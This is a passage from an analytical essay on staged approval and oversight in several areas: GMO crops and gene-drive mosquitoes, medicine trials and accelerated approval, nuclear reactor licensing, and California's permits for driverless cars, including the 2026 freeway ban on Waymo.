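Developers complain that governments may refuse the last step whatever the evidence from the first two. In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied to have its insect-resistant maize 1507 approved for growing in Europe. The EU's food safety authority repeatedly judged it unlikely to do harm if growers took suitable precautions. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, which fell short of the weighted majority needed to reject it, but the Commission still did not approve it. Since 2015 governments have also been able to ban the growing of an authorised crop for reasons unrelated to safety, such as farm policy.

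A country may have good reasons to refuse a safe crop, and the directive lets governments consider ethics. But a developer learns only after paying for years of trials that safety was not the main objection, which gives the next developer less reason to pay for good evidence. Governments could reduce this waste by stating such objections before field trials begin.

The opposite complaint is that field trials are too small to reveal ecological harm. Suppose one plant in a million passes a modified gene to a wild relative. A trial with 10,000 plants has about a 1 per cent chance of showing this even once, while a billion plants on commercial farms would pass the gene on about 1,000 times. *Regulating genetic engineering* (2015) argues that people who call the rules excessive wrongly assume that the risks are fully known in advance.

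Larger trials can find effects that small ones miss. Between 2000 and 2003, British researchers compared herbicide-tolerant crops with conventional ones on about 60 fields per crop, sowing half of each field with each kind. They found fewer weeds and fewer of some insects among the modified beet and oilseed rape, but more among the modified maize. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers used on the crops, so laboratory work on the plants would not have revealed them. Even these trials could not show what would happen to birds, for example, if a whole region changed its crops. The directive leaves such effects to monitoring after sale, when they may be hard to undo. It states that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, but says only that governments should seek ways to retrieve them in an emergency.

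### New genomic techniques

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GMO rules also cover organisms made with newer methods of changing DNA at a chosen point. Plant breeders objected that some of these plants were no different from ones they could have bred conventionally. According to the European Commission, a regulation largely in line with this argument entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover these plants.

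The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes the two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants, except that a public database lists them and their seed bags carry labels. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and governments may still ban farmers from growing them.

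NGT-1 plants skip the three steps because they resemble conventional plants. This has the same weakness as the American clearance of medical devices, since a small change can have a large effect. But breeders have long produced comparable changes without this review, and it would be odd to demand field trials for an engineered plant but not for an equivalent conventional one. The European Parliament also insisted that no plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides could count as NGT-1. The British trials support excluding herbicide-tolerant plants, because the effects they found depended on how farmers would use the plants.

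### Gene drives

All three steps depend on the assumption that a small release stays small. A gene drive is a genetic modification that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread widely from a small release. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and Oxford, is developing gene drives for the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. In one version, females that inherit the modification from both parents cannot produce eggs, so the population collapses.

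Suppose a drive works perfectly, does its carriers no harm and starts in 1 per cent of the population's copies of a gene:

- At the start, 0.99 of the copies are unmodified.
- A mosquito passes on an unmodified copy only if both of its own copies are unmodified, so the share squares in each generation: 0.99² ≈ 0.98, then 0.98² ≈ 0.96.
- After n generations it is 0.99 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 0.53 after six generations and below 0.01 after nine.

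An ordinary modification with no advantage would stay at about 1 per cent. Releasing a tenth as many mosquitoes would delay the drive by only three or four generations. Real drives spread more slowly because they are imperfect and may weaken their carriers, but the regulator still cannot limit exposure just by keeping the release small.

The World Health Organization's guidance on modified mosquitoes, which it updated in 2021, recommends four phases:

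1. Laboratory studies, including tests in large indoor cages.
2. Field trials under physical or ecological confinement, for example in outdoor cages or on an isolated island.
3. Open releases of increasing size and duration, to measure the effect on mosquitoes and on disease.
4. Wider use, with continued monitoring.

The US National Academies proposed almost the same sequence in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), with a planning phase at the start. They found too little evidence at that time to support releasing any gene-drive organism, but enough potential benefit to justify laboratory work and tightly controlled field trials.

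Target Malaria's drives are still in the first phase. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that the drives have eliminated caged populations, but a cage has no predators, seasons or neighbouring populations. The second phase is difficult because mosquitoes can leave an island by boat or on the wind. For an unrestricted drive, the first open trial might also be the full release.

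Some researchers therefore want to test gene drives that fade out. In a "daisy-chain" drive, proposed by Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, the modification has several parts. Part C makes part B spread, and B makes A spread, but nothing makes C spread. As carriers mate with wild mosquitoes, C becomes rare, then B stops spreading, and then A does too. Other designs spread only if carriers exceed a certain share of the local population, so a few stray mosquitoes would not establish the modification in a new area, and people could reverse the change by releasing enough unmodified mosquitoes.

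Self-limiting gene drives would give regulators something like a small open trial, but a trial of a drive that dies out cannot show how one that persists would behave over hundreds of generations. The parts of a daisy-chain drive might also recombine into a drive that does not stop. A regulator might do better to approve only self-limiting drives, even for routine use, and accept the need for repeated releases.

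### Burkina Faso, 2025

Target Malaria has also practised with mosquitoes that carry no gene drive. In 2019 it released sterile males in Burkina Faso, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa. The next step was a strain whose males father mostly sons, which do not bite. According to the consortium's account, quoted in Pulse Ghana's *Here’s why Capt. Traoré banned Bill Gates-backed ‘modified mosquito’ project*, the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release in July 2025, an ethics committee agreed, and a small release took place on 11 August.

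Later that month the government halted the project, sealed its facilities and ordered the remaining samples destroyed. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* lists the official reasons as biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Nobody reported an accident. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* describes a long campaign by local groups, who objected to the use of African countries as testing grounds, and a military government that was already expelling foreign organisations.

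The regulators had followed their procedure, but it did not settle whether the country wanted the technology. Even a harmless first step commits people to a course of action, and opponents who reject its intended outcome have reason to object at the start. Delay also does harm, since malaria killed more than 16,000 people in Burkina Faso in 2023.

Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes in an African country by 2030. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, told reporters that African countries should assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. But one country's decision may not be enough, because mosquitoes released in Ghana could carry the modification into Burkina Faso, whatever Burkina Faso's government had decided.

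## Medicines: early permission and evidence owed later

A medicine reaches only the people who take it, so regulators can limit exposure to it more easily than exposure to a gene drive. They do this by requiring a series of trials, each usually larger than the last. For some serious diseases, they let companies start selling a medicine before the series is complete, on condition that the companies supply the missing evidence later.

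### The ladder of trials

Companies first test a new medicine on cells and animals. Trials in people then follow in phases:

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | The company, unless the regulator or an ethics committee objects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the medicine seem to work, and at what dose? | The company, usually after discussing the next trial with the regulator |
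| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Is it better than a placebo or the existing treatment, and what are its common side effects? | The regulator, which allows or refuses sale |
| 4 | Thousands or more, after sale begins | Does it have rare or slow side effects? | The regulator, which can add warnings or withdraw approval |

Most drug candidates drop out before approval. According to the American trade association BIO, 52 per cent of candidates that entered phase 1 between 2011 and 2020 went on to phase 2, and only 29 per cent of those in phase 2 went on to phase 3. At these rates, about 8 per cent of the original candidates would eventually win approval. Companies have their own reasons to stop early, since phase 3 is expensive and they have no customers to lose yet.

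Even phase 3 trials can miss uncommon side effects. *From Signal to Certainty*, a review of evidence standards for lung medicines, puts the average phase 3 trial at about 630 patients. If half of them take the new medicine and none has a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect up to about 1 patient in 100, by the rule of three.

### The first dose

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The German company TeGenero hoped the antibody would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by activating T cells, a kind of white blood cell. T cells normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them with only one, as *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains.

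Scientists already knew that drugs of this kind could make T cells multiply and release cytokines, the chemical messengers that drive inflammation. The animal tests still looked reassuring, because monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher. But the monkeys' cytokine levels had risen slightly, which the review article *TGN1412* lists as a sign that should have prompted more caution.

Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes, all six who had received the drug were ill, and they later had lung and kidney failure. All survived, some with permanent injuries. If staff had waited a day after dosing the first man, the drug would probably have injured one person instead of six.

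The monkeys were a poor guide partly because their T cells carry the drug's target, a receptor called CD28, in a different pattern from human T cells, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design. A British inquiry chaired by Sir Gordon Duff calculated that the first dose would have occupied about 90 per cent of the men's CD28 receptors. The dose was a small fraction of what monkeys could tolerate, but enough to produce nearly the drug's maximum effect in a person.

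The inquiry recommended that researchers give a risky new drug to one volunteer first and wait before dosing anyone else. It also said they should work out the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people and start there if that was below the dose suggested by animal tests. The European Medicines Agency included both ideas in its 2007 guidance.

Waiting between doses protects the other volunteers only if somebody acts on what happens to the first. In a French trial of the experimental drug BIA 10-2474, more than 80 volunteers took smaller amounts without serious harm. Then, in January 2016, a man in a later group went into hospital on a Sunday evening. Staff gave the other five men in his group their next dose the following morning. The hospitalized man died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

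### Selling before the evidence is complete

Patients with a fatal disease may die before phase 3 trials end. In 1992, under pressure from patients' groups, the FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can win this approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink, which takes months rather than years to measure. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show whether patients live longer or better.

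The EU has offered a similar conditional authorisation since 2006. The company must show that the medicine addresses an unmet medical need, that its benefits appear to outweigh its risks and that full data are likely to follow. Unlike an American authorisation, which continues until somebody ends it, the EU one lapses after a year unless the authorities renew it, so a company that has not produced the data must keep applying for renewal.

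Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, went through the whole American process. In June 2020 the FDA approved it for patients whose cancer had grown despite chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose combined with another drug, or ordinary chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that half the patients on Zepzelca alone had died by 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months on chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval for this use on 30 September 2026. Zepzelca caused far fewer severe side effects than chemotherapy, so some patients might reasonably have preferred it, but the trial was meant to confirm that the drug lengthened survival.

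### What became of the promised trials

Three recent studies report the outcomes of such approvals for cancer drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) follows every such approval granted in the United States from 1992 to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines American and Chinese approvals based on trials with no comparison group.

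| Study | Approvals | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues, United States | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Naci and colleagues, United States | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Du and colleagues, United States | 161 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| Du and colleagues, China | 105 | 24% | 2% | 74% |

Because Du and colleagues counted approvals up to August 2025, many of the companies had had little time to finish their trials. China's scheme is also much newer than the American one.

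The FDA sometimes converts a drug to full approval without evidence that it helps patients live longer. Naci and colleagues found such evidence for only 25 of the 51 converted uses; for the other 26, the FDA had again accepted surrogate endpoints. Some of those drugs may still improve patients' lives, but companies often fail to find out. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions that Tibau and colleagues studied, only 35 had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

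The median time was 3.1 years for conversions to full approval and 3.8 years for withdrawals. The true delays are longer, because these figures leave out unresolved cases. Full approval took a median of 2.2 years when trials showed longer survival and 3.7 years when they did not, so a long wait is weak evidence against the drug.

Starting the confirmatory trial late seems to delay the outcome by years. The outcome took a median of 3.0 years when the trial was already under way at approval, and 6.0 years when it was not. One reason is that once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients have little incentive to join a trial and risk ending up in the comparison group. But companies may also start trials early for the drugs they believe in most, so requiring every company to start early might save less than the three-year difference.

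In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards, and to set conditions on how the company runs it. Companies must now report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval through a quicker procedure. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a law firm's briefing, explains that some companies had enrolled nobody, or had not settled a trial plan, more than a year after approval. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, noted in May that the FDA had not yet published its final guidance on the new rules.

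It is too early to say how much the reform has shortened delays, but the reform cannot explain the recent rise in withdrawals. *Withdrawn*, FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals, has 31 entries up to November 2024. It shows no withdrawals between late 2013 and early 2020, but 14 in 2021 and 2022, before the law changed. The agency already had enough power to end many of these approvals by pressing companies to act.

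The FDA still refuses some applications. In September 2026 Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew a request for accelerated approval of another lung cancer drug after the agency judged their mid-stage data too weak. The companies had nearly finished enrolling patients in a larger trial, as Choudhury reported in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*.

### Vioxx and the limits of reporting

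The search for harm continues after full approval. In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Trials with about 5,000 patients on the drug had shown no increase in heart attacks. In a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis the next year, patients on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which nobody could rule out because the trial had no placebo group.

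A trial of about 2,600 people confirmed in 2004 that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, although Merck had designed the trial to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes or similar events occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then, and the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

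Most countries have a system for collecting reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. These reports do not reveal how often a side effect occurs, because many cases go unreported and the system does not record how many people took the medicine. Analysts instead ask whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a medicine:

- Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new medicine concern liver failure, which is 2 per cent.
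- Liver failure makes up 0.4 per cent of reports about all other medicines.
- The ratio is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5. A common rule is to investigate any ratio of at least 2 that rests on three or more reports and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Relying on doctors to notice side effects works best for harms that are otherwise rare. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller. In the 2004 trial, Vioxx caused about 7 extra events for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen one extra event about every three years, among others that would have happened anyway. To detect such a harm, researchers have to compare users with similar non-users, in a trial or in medical records. The FDA has since built Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and health records covering many millions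 of people.

Liver injuries are easier to notice. In April 2026 the FDA proposed withdrawing Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels. UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* (2026) reports that officials had linked the drug to liver injuries, including eight deaths and dozens of hospital admissions, since it went on sale. The agency also objects that the developer reassessed some patients' results after learning who had taken the drug, and did not tell officials. Amgen, which later bought the developer, disputes the case for withdrawal and says the reassessment corrected a few errors.

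Later safety warnings are common for drugs that reach the market early. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 new cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took later safety action on 36 of them, and for half of those it did so within 2.2 years. Most actions were new warnings, but two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The agency acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to examine safety, and on 24 of the other 39. The difference may arise because safety studies uncover more harm, or because the FDA required them for drugs it was already worried about. The study did not compare these drugs with cancer drugs given ordinary approval.

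### Does caution cost lives?

Economists have long argued that drug regulators are too cautious, because an official who approves a dangerous drug may face a public inquiry, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it existed. The best-known early evidence came from Sam Peltzman in 1973. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and calculated that patients had lost more from going without new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

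Part of the fall had other causes. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which had not tightened its rules in the same way. The difference suggests that the American law still had a substantial effect. A more serious problem is that Peltzman inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, and sales are poor evidence that a drug works, as the long use of DES shows.

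Later researchers studied the speed of review separately from the standard of proof. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than those approved at other times. Extra reviewers can save time without lowering standards, but a deadline may push officials to decide before they are ready.

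The standard of proof should also depend on the disease. A conventional trial accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does nothing. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They proposed accepting a chance of about 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By their figures, the FDA is too strict with drugs for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient with those for prostate cancer.

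Naci and colleagues modelled the effects of accelerated approval for 90 cancer treatments. About 179,000 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, used these treatments before their approvals were settled and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. But three approvals account for two-thirds of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs with no proven effect on survival. Each year of life gained cost about $263,000 extra, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. If early access had lasted no longer than 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, that cost would have fallen to about $179,000. The model probably misses some benefits, since it counts no gain where survival data were lacking and leaves out quality of life. The results support allowing early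 sale and enforcing a short deadline for the evidence, rather than ending early sale.

### Treatments for one patient

A deadline is little help when there will never be enough patients for a large trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare and often fatal liver disorder, using a gene-editing treatment designed to correct his mutation. The treatment had edited 42 per cent of liver cells in mice, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*. The baby improved, but hardly anyone else could use the same product.

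In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for such cases, and draft guidance followed in February. Under FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a developer has to:

- identify the specific defect that causes the disease;
- aim the treatment at that defect or its direct effects;
- know how the disease develops without treatment;
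- confirm that the treatment reached its target;
- show that patients improved.

Researchers compare treated patients with the usual course of the untreated disease instead of with a comparison group. If a disease has killed nearly every child who had it by the age of two, a few treated children who are healthy at four are strong evidence that the treatment works. The evidence is weaker for a disease that comes and goes, because a patient might have improved anyway. The agency expects the first trial in people to also provide the main evidence for approval, so one trial largely replaces the separate phases. The agency can require developers to keep collecting safety data after approval, and a developer seeking accelerated approval would generally need to have its confirmatory study under way.

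Further drafts deal with how much evidence from one treatment can be used to support another. In June the FDA (2026) described how developers could reuse earlier data if they justified its relevance. A draft of 27 October would let a single application cover many versions of a gene-editing product, each aimed at a different mutation. *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, explains that the developer would first agree limits on how far the versions may differ. The developer could then usually add a version within those limits based on laboratory tests alone. The FDA would still expect clinical data if laboratory results do not reliably predict what happens in patients.

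This is safer than clearing each medical device by its resemblance to the last one, because fixed limits stop small differences from adding up. But each version has a new guide, the part that directs the editor to a place in the DNA, and that guide could also direct it to wrong places. The FDA therefore wants a separate check for stray edits in every version. Judging safety depends heavily on that check, because results from a few patients reveal little. Even if ten patients come to no harm, a serious side effect could still affect one in four. Withdrawing approval would protect only future patients, since doctors cannot simply reverse an edit.

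Some developers doubt they can use the framework. BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* quotes Deanna Portero of the Orphan Therapeutics Accelerator, who objects that the FDA expects manufacturing close to commercial standards before the first patient is treated. She says that university teams cannot meet those standards and that companies see too little profit in treating so few people to pay to meet them.

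## Whether a regulator can really stop a project

Refusing to let a finished nuclear reactor run is much harder than stopping a drug after phase 2, because the reactor cost billions and has hardly any other use. When a drug fails at that stage, the company loses the cost of its trials and there is nothing to dismantle. A company that knows its regulator will find it hard to refuse can expect to get its way. Nuclear power has a long record of such decisions, and in a recent case a regulator took back part of a permission for driverless cars.

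### Building before safety was settled

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed American reactors, received a report from its safety advisers that was noncommittal at best. The AEC still issued a provisional construction permit that August, without a public hearing. Three labour unions challenged the permit.

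American law required a company to get a permit to build a reactor and, later, a licence to operate it. To grant the permit, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) needed only enough information to be reasonably assured that a reactor of the proposed general type could run at the proposed site without undue risk. The AEC conceded that nobody had yet shown that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. It expected research to settle the question before the plant was ready.

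A federal appeals court set the permit aside in 1960, holding that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The court thought it "plainly probable, in a high degree" that the company would get its operating licence if the permit stood (judgment published by Justia). The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1961 by seven votes to two.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that reactor design was changing fast and that engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked unsolvable beforehand. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC had no authority to consider the investment when deciding on the licence. Brennan also refused to assume that all the remaining safeguards would fail. Before the reactor could run, the AEC would need a full report on its hazards, a public report from its safety advisers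 and a hearing that the unions could join. The company would then raise the power in steps, with another hearing at each one.

Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, doubted that a regulator would stop a project after a company had spent millions on it. By then, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same fear in 1954, but he withdrew an amendment on the point after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent.

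Douglas's argument holds even if the regulator is honest. Suppose a reactor costs $10 billion to build and would then supply electricity worth $12 billion more than it costs to run. Before construction, the reactor is worth building only if its expected harm is below $2 billion. After construction, the $10 billion has been spent whatever the regulator decides, so the reactor is worth running as long as its expected harm is below $12 billion. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits will therefore accept six times as much expected harm after construction as before. A safety standard that ignores costs and benefits, like the one the majority relied on, avoids this. But "reasonable assurance" is a matter of judgement, which the investment can influence without anyone mentioning it.

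Fermi 1 got its licence, and the operators began raising its power in December 1965. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum 2016) describes what followed. In June 1966 the liquid sodium coolant was leaving one fuel element 20 to 25 per cent hotter than others, and in August, at half power, the difference was 40 to 47 per cent. Workers suspected faulty thermometers and moved four fuel elements to check. They restarted the reactor in October, and at about 15 per cent of full power the radiation alarms went off. Loose metal had blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel elements had partly melted. The NRC's *Fermi*, an official history of the site, records no abnormal release of radiation. The reactor took three years and nine months to restart, and in 1972 the company decided to close it.

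The accident supports Douglas less than it might seem to. The loose metal came from a part that designers had added late to limit the damage if the core melted, so a full safety finding before construction could easily have missed it. The stepwise rise in power gave a warning, as the majority had hoped, but the operators went on without finding out what it meant. Requiring them to explain any abnormal reading before restarting would probably have done more good than an earlier hearing.

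### Refusals after the money was spent

German authorities licensed reactors through partial permits, each covering some of the work. The first also rested on a provisional judgement that the whole plant could be safe at that site. At Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz, the state of Rhineland-Palatinate granted the first permit on 9 January 1975, and construction began a week later. Ministerium für Umwelt und Forsten Rheinland-Pfalz's *Genehmigung nach § 7 Abs. 3 des Atomgesetzes* (2004), the permit to close the plant permanently, lists eight partial permits. The last dates from February 1986, days before the reactor first started up.

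On 9 September 1988, after about 13 months of commercial operation, the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant had to stop because Germany's Federal Administrative Court declared its first permit unlawful. The plant stood in an earthquake-prone basin, so the builders had moved it about 70 metres from the planned position, but the authorities had not properly reassessed it after the move. Seven later permits could not make up for this flaw in the first. Hüser (1990) noted in the parliamentary question *AKW Mülheim-Kärlich* that the government's reactor safety commission had discussed the plant several times before the first permit.

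The state issued a new permit, but the courts struck that down too, and the owner, RWE, lost its final appeal in 1998. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that RWE expected to lose about DM 11.5 billion, including DM 7 billion in construction costs. RWE complained that merely formal reasons were keeping one of the world's safest plants shut. The courts found that nobody had adequately dealt with the earthquake risk, though they never found the plant dangerous. Dealing with that risk in 1975 would have cost very little.

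At Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, the problem was evacuation. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC, which had taken over licensing from the AEC, required a workable emergency plan for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in planning, and the state's governor supported the county. The NRC granted the finished plant a full licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the state to close it. The plant had cost nearly $6 billion and had never supplied power commercially.

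The Kalkar breeder was finished in 1985 at a cost of about DM 7 billion. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which issued the permits, had turned against the project and withheld the operating licence. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the federal government could give the state binding instructions on the licence. But the project had lost most of its political support, and the federal research minister cancelled it in March 1991.

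So a project can be refused at the end, but it took a court in one case and a hostile state government in each of the others. At Shoreham, the agency responsible for reactor safety was willing to let the plant run. The companies did not bear all of the risk, although Brennan had supposed they would. Electricity customers paid most of the cost of Shoreham through their bills. RWE dropped a claim for damages against Rhineland-Palatinate after the federal government allowed the company to generate extra nuclear electricity elsewhere.

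A refusal is easier to make when the company can fix the problem. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused a licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the contractors' quality checks. The company had the work inspected again, and the board approved the plant that October.

### Deciding earlier, or more often

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles the design and the site before construction starts. The company then has to pass the inspections and tests listed in the licence to show that it built what it promised. Opponents can get a hearing at that stage only if they show that the plant has failed or will fail one of the tests. The first reactors to go through the whole process were two at Vogtle, in Georgia, which received their licences in 2012 and began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

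This largely answers Douglas's objection, because the main decision comes before most of the spending. But it requires a nearly complete design, which suits a standard reactor better than the first of a new kind. TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming, therefore chose the older two-step route and applied for a construction permit in 2024. The NRC's newest licensing framework, Part 53, was written for advanced reactors of any type and offers both routes.

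In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. A deadline can stop officials from delaying a project until it is abandoned, but it can also push them into approving one before they are ready, as research on American drug approvals suggests. Approval remains a requirement only if a project must wait when officials miss the deadline. The old American chemicals law instead let companies proceed.

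Britain divides the work into smaller stages. A nuclear site licence lets the Office for Nuclear Regulation set "hold points" during construction and commissioning, such as the first pour of safety-related concrete or the loading of fuel. The company cannot pass a hold point without the regulator's consent. Less money is at stake between hold points than between a construction permit and an operating licence, and a refusal usually causes a delay while the company fixes something. Hold points help with faults in construction, but they do not help much if the whole design or site turns out to be wrong when the plant is nearly finished, so the early decisions still have to be sound.

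### California's ladder for driverless cars

A reactor can run at reduced power, but a regulator cannot move it to a safer site. A fleet of cars is much easier to restrict, and California has recently shown how.

A company that wants to run driverless cars there needs a series of permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current steps, which the state adopted in April:

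1. Testing with a safety driver in the car.
2. Testing without a driver.
3. Commercial deployment.

The company must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Most of the assurance has to come from the safety case, because 50,000 miles of testing can detect only very unsafe cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury rule out only injury rates above about one every 17,000 miles.

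Few companies reach the later stages of California's permit system for autonomous vehicles. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits to deploy without one. Cruise, one of the three, lost its driverless permits after an accident involving a pedestrian in 2023. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), oversees passenger services. In August 2026, it ruled on a new passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted because it was expanding its service area and adding a new vehicle (CPUC, 2026).

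The April rules also let the DMV limit how many vehicles a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Without these narrower options, a regulator may hesitate to suspend a whole permit over a fault that affects one kind of road.

### The order against Waymo

In November 2025 Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways, and the DMV extended its permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). But some cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

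The changes did not solve the problem. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

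Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To return its robotaxis to freeways, it must give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

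That reply is accurate, but it also supports the timing, because the DMV acted on a repeated fault before it could kill a road worker. A better objection is that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, so a ban could cause more injuries than it prevents by sending passengers back to ordinary taxis. But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and a good average is little evidence about what a car will do in a closed lane full of workers. The order was also narrow enough to leave most of the benefit in place.

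The order cost the company far less than closing a reactor would cost its owner. The cars can still earn money on other roads while engineers work on the software, and the DMV can lift the restriction as soon as it is satisfied. If Waymo had built thousands of cars that could run only on freeways, the DMV would have found the decision much harder.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

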